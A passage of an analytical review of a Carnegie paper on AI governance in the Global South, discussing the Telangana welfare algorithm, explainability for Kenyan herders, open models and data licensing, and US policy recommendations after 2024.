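This is one of the paper's most practical points, because a company could largely fix the problem by changing who reports to whom. But the paper doesn't describe any complaint that failed in this way, and a customer in Ohio may have nearly as much trouble finding the right team. The contrast between governments is stronger, because the United States can regulate its own companies, while a poorer country has to worry that strict rules will drive away investment it badly wants.

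### The food cards of Telangana

The paper's second distinction is between technical and sociotechnical views of AI. In the sociotechnical view, AI and the societies that make and use it shape each other, so testing only the software will miss some of the harm. The main example is a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana. According to the paper, the system removed 1.9 million claimants, and a recheck of 200,000 of them found that about 15,000, or 7%, had been wrongly removed.

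The original investigation, the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), gives details that change what this figure means. The state had cancelled food cards held by families, so each mistake could affect several people. The rechecked cases also weren't a random sample, because they came from applications filed after a Supreme Court order. The state received 491,899 applications, and by July 2022 officials had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%.

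Families with a good case were probably more likely to apply, so the error rate for all cancelled cards could be lower than 7.5%. It could also be higher, if officials were reluctant to overturn earlier decisions. The software may not have caused every cancellation, because the state's count begins in 2014, two years before the software arrived.

The system combined data from up to 30 government databases and looked for anything that would disqualify a family, such as a car. Amnesty International (2024) also notes reports that the system attributed assets to the wrong people. In one case it confused Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but they accepted its result over the word of his wife, Bismillah Bee. When she found the car's real owner, they admitted the mistake but then refused her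 on grounds of income, which was also wrong, according to the investigation.

A better matching program might have avoided the first error, but the officials would still have deferred to the software, and the rule would still have left a poor family to prove its innocence. A purely technical view leaves out both problems.

A state official defended the system, saying that in-person checks had been opaque and had led to corruption. That is a serious argument, and answering it would require an error rate for the old method, which the investigation doesn't include. The case is also a poor example of the paper's argument about imported AI, because an Indian company, Posidex Technologies, built the system for an Indian state government.

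### Sociotechnical supremacy

A country has technological supremacy when its technology is the most advanced. Anthony and her co-authors add the idea of "sociotechnical supremacy", which a country has when its developers' values, biases and worldviews spread through the models they export. The idea develops the argument about neutrality that Anthony made when she joined Carnegie.

The evidence is uneven. Image generators asked for an "Indian person" tended to produce older men in turbans. This shows a model can expose Indian users to a stereotype, but not that they come to share it.

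Uber is a better example. Its software matches individual drivers with individual jobs, which suited people in richer countries who wanted to add to their earnings. In countries where taxi drivers relied on informal networks and strong unions, the same design made it harder for drivers to bargain together. According to the paper, drivers have also reportedly gained steadier incomes. Some countries might accept that trade, but the software arrived before they had decided whether to accept it.

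Anthony and colleagues also argue that the United States can give up sociotechnical supremacy without losing its technological lead. This claim is hard to reconcile with their premise that every model carries its makers' assumptions. If the premise is right, a country that supplies most of the world's models will spread its assumptions, even unintentionally, unless the buyers can change the models.

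### Explanations for Kenyan herders

The third distinction is between a principle and its use in practice. Many AI guidelines call for "explainability", meaning that people should be able to understand why a system gave a particular result. The paper examines who gets the explanation. In its example, Kenyan herders used image-recognition software that kept diagnosing healthy local cattle as malnourished because, according to the paper, its developers had trained it on heavier Western breeds. The developers might have been able to learn this from the model, but the herders couldn't.

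The case comes from interviews by Effoduh (2024) in *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI*, one of the companion articles. The app's ideal weights resembled those of breeds such as Holstein and Angus, but Effoduh is more cautious about the cause, writing that unrepresentative data "may be partly responsible". The herders suspected that the software didn't suit their animals but had no way to check. Some then found it hard to justify following its treatment advice, even when it may have been sound.

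A plain statement of which breeds the model had been trained on would have helped them more than a technical explanation of how it worked. But correcting the diagnoses would have required pictures of Boran and Sahiwal cattle.

Effoduh also describes a remedy tried in Tanzania, where a women's health organisation was using AI to interpret ultrasound scans. Some patients became worried when the AI gave warnings without reasons. The developers trained the organisation's staff, many of them midwives, who then explained the results in Swahili, including the possible errors. Effoduh reports that this improved understanding and trust, but gives no measurements.

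### What openness costs

Openness, the free release of code, models or data, seems an obvious way to reduce dependence on a few companies, because a country that can copy and modify a model is less likely to get stuck with one supplier. Anthony and colleagues credit openness with helping to produce models for Indian and Southeast Asian languages.

But open models can also deepen dependence. Developers built SeaLLM, one of the Southeast Asian models, on Meta's Llama 2, which Meta released with licence restrictions. Google's free TensorFlow software works well with Google's own chips, so developers who use it may end up renting Google's cloud computers. Google also influences what people build with the software.

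Communities with little written material online have to record their languages and knowledge before a model can learn from them, and technologists often then expect them to give this data away as open data. A company could profit from knowledge that an indigenous community had kept for generations. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, has responded by writing more protective licences.

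Yet strict control over data can hurt the same communities. Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, wanted to use publicly available biblical texts in more than 300 languages. The Jehovah's Witnesses held the copyright, and the researchers ran into restrictions when they asked for formal access. The paper supports both protective licences and wider copyright exceptions for research, but these are consistent only if somebody decides whose permission matters. The paper leaves most of that decision to national law and the communities.

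Countries hoping to build on open models may have little time to do so. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

### Does one category fit?

Some of the paper's figures on concentration are weak. For example, it compares the market value of six technology companies with the GDP of African countries, although market value is a stock of wealth and GDP is a year's output. Later evidence supports the basic claim better. The World Bank reports that developers in a few economies make most AI models and that a few languages dominate the training data. Okolo and Raji say that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States.

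China fits the picture less well. Okolo and Raji attribute 69.7% of AI patents to China and 14.2% to the United States. A country with that many patents is plainly a producer, even though patents are a poor measure of who has the best models. The paper counts China as part of the Global South but says little about its role as a supplier.

AI use has also spread very unevenly within the Global South. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, according to the World Bank. The Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT usage. Worldwide, 2.2 billion people are still offline. A software firm in Bangalore may need better terms from its American suppliers, but such terms would do little for a village without reliable electricity.

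Anthony and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, writing that the Global South is "not a monolith" and that power matters more than location. This is a reasonable defence of "Global Majority" as a way of noticing who gets hurt, but the term is less useful for deciding what to do, since the Indian firm and the village need different things. Effoduh, who also uses "Global South", concedes that it is arguably outdated and implies too simple a division.

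The paper also acknowledges that most of the harms have older causes, including colonialism and racism, and that AI mainly increases their scale. The Telangana case suggests that AI can also add a problem of its own. Losing the food card was dangerous because the families were poor, but the software made the decision harder to challenge. An activist who helped them said that people could once get answers from local officials, who now "just don't know".

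Researchers also disagree about which risks matter most. The paper says that the main AI risks in the Global South involve extraction and exclusion much more than the "systemic failures" that worry safety researchers in rich countries. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) instead emphasize the risks of advanced systems in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. The two concerns are compatible, because a country that can't get a company to fix a cattle app would have even less influence over a dangerous system running abroad.

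The World Bank is more optimistic than the paper about AI's benefits. It agrees that concentration creates dependence, but points out that other countries can now adapt expensive models without paying to develop them. In its announcement of the *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank (2026) estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries. These figures estimate potential gains, which depend on electricity, internet access and skills that many places lack.

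### The recommendations after 2024

Much of the paper's advice is for the US government, and this part is now the most outdated. Anthony and her colleagues wanted the government to apply abroad the principles it was adopting at home, particularly those in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order has since been revoked, so the United States has much less of a domestic model to extend.

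They also suggested using export controls or trade agreements to stop companies from dictating terms to other countries. Export controls are an awkward tool for this. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, as the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes it, would have sorted countries into tiers and restricted where companies could deploy the most advanced models. The government rescinded it before it took effect. A rule like that determines which countries may have the technology, but doesn't make companies accountable to their customers there. US controls can also apply to an American company's servers in another country, so a government can still be subject to decisions made in Washington even if the hardware is within its borders.

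The paper's objection to exporting American values inside AI is in tension with its call for US policy to ensure that AI reflects "American values of equity". It addresses this by recommending that Washington listen to regional bodies and push exporters to respect the importing country's standards or international ones. That would leave more of the choice with the importing country, but it works less well where the country has no standards yet or where the government itself is responsible for the harm, as in Telangana.

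The advice to standards bodies is to include more people from the Global Majority and train newcomers. The political climate has become less favourable to this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a worldwide reluctance to cooperate on common digital standards. International engineering bodies can still admit new members without waiting for the US government, but the training and travel need funding.

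The advice to companies depends least on US policy, though they are not obliged to follow it. They could connect their regional offices to the teams responsible for AI harms, and have their research centres in places like Accra and Nairobi work on local problems.

Aid agencies were supposed to help local organisations, journalists and unions detect harm, and to support low-tech alternatives for when a system fails. USAID's closure removed the obvious American agency for this work. It also left the Federal Trade Commission without its partner in a joint effort to protect digital consumers in Africa, which Anthony had described as promising in 2023. Private money can replace some of this support. The paper recommends grants for reporting on AI from the Pulitzer Center, which also supported the investigation in Telangana.

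The recommendations to governments in the Global South have held up better. A country that acts alone in taxing American technology companies risks a dispute with the United States, so Anthony and colleagues propose that countries negotiate together, using the size of their combined markets. They saw opportunities in the G20 presidencies of Brazil and South Africa, both now over, and in the African Union's AI strategy. The African Union released that strategy in July 2024, and Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance, informed by dozens of African experts, that could lead to a binding agreement. Tombe (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, likewise argues for stronger regional and national responses because global governance alone won't be enough.

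Bargaining together is difficult when each government also wants the next data centre or research laboratory for itself. The paper says only that success will depend on how strong the ties between countries are. Competition between American and Chinese suppliers might help, because an African government with offers from both can ask for more. Shinn (2026), in *US, China, and AI Competition in Africa*, summarises an article by Alice Chen and Neel Sukhatme which finds that the American approach centres on companies and domestic policy, and the Chinese one on state strategy and infrastructure. The Social Science Research Council warns that African countries could instead become "pawns" in the contest, which seems more likely for a country negotiating alone.
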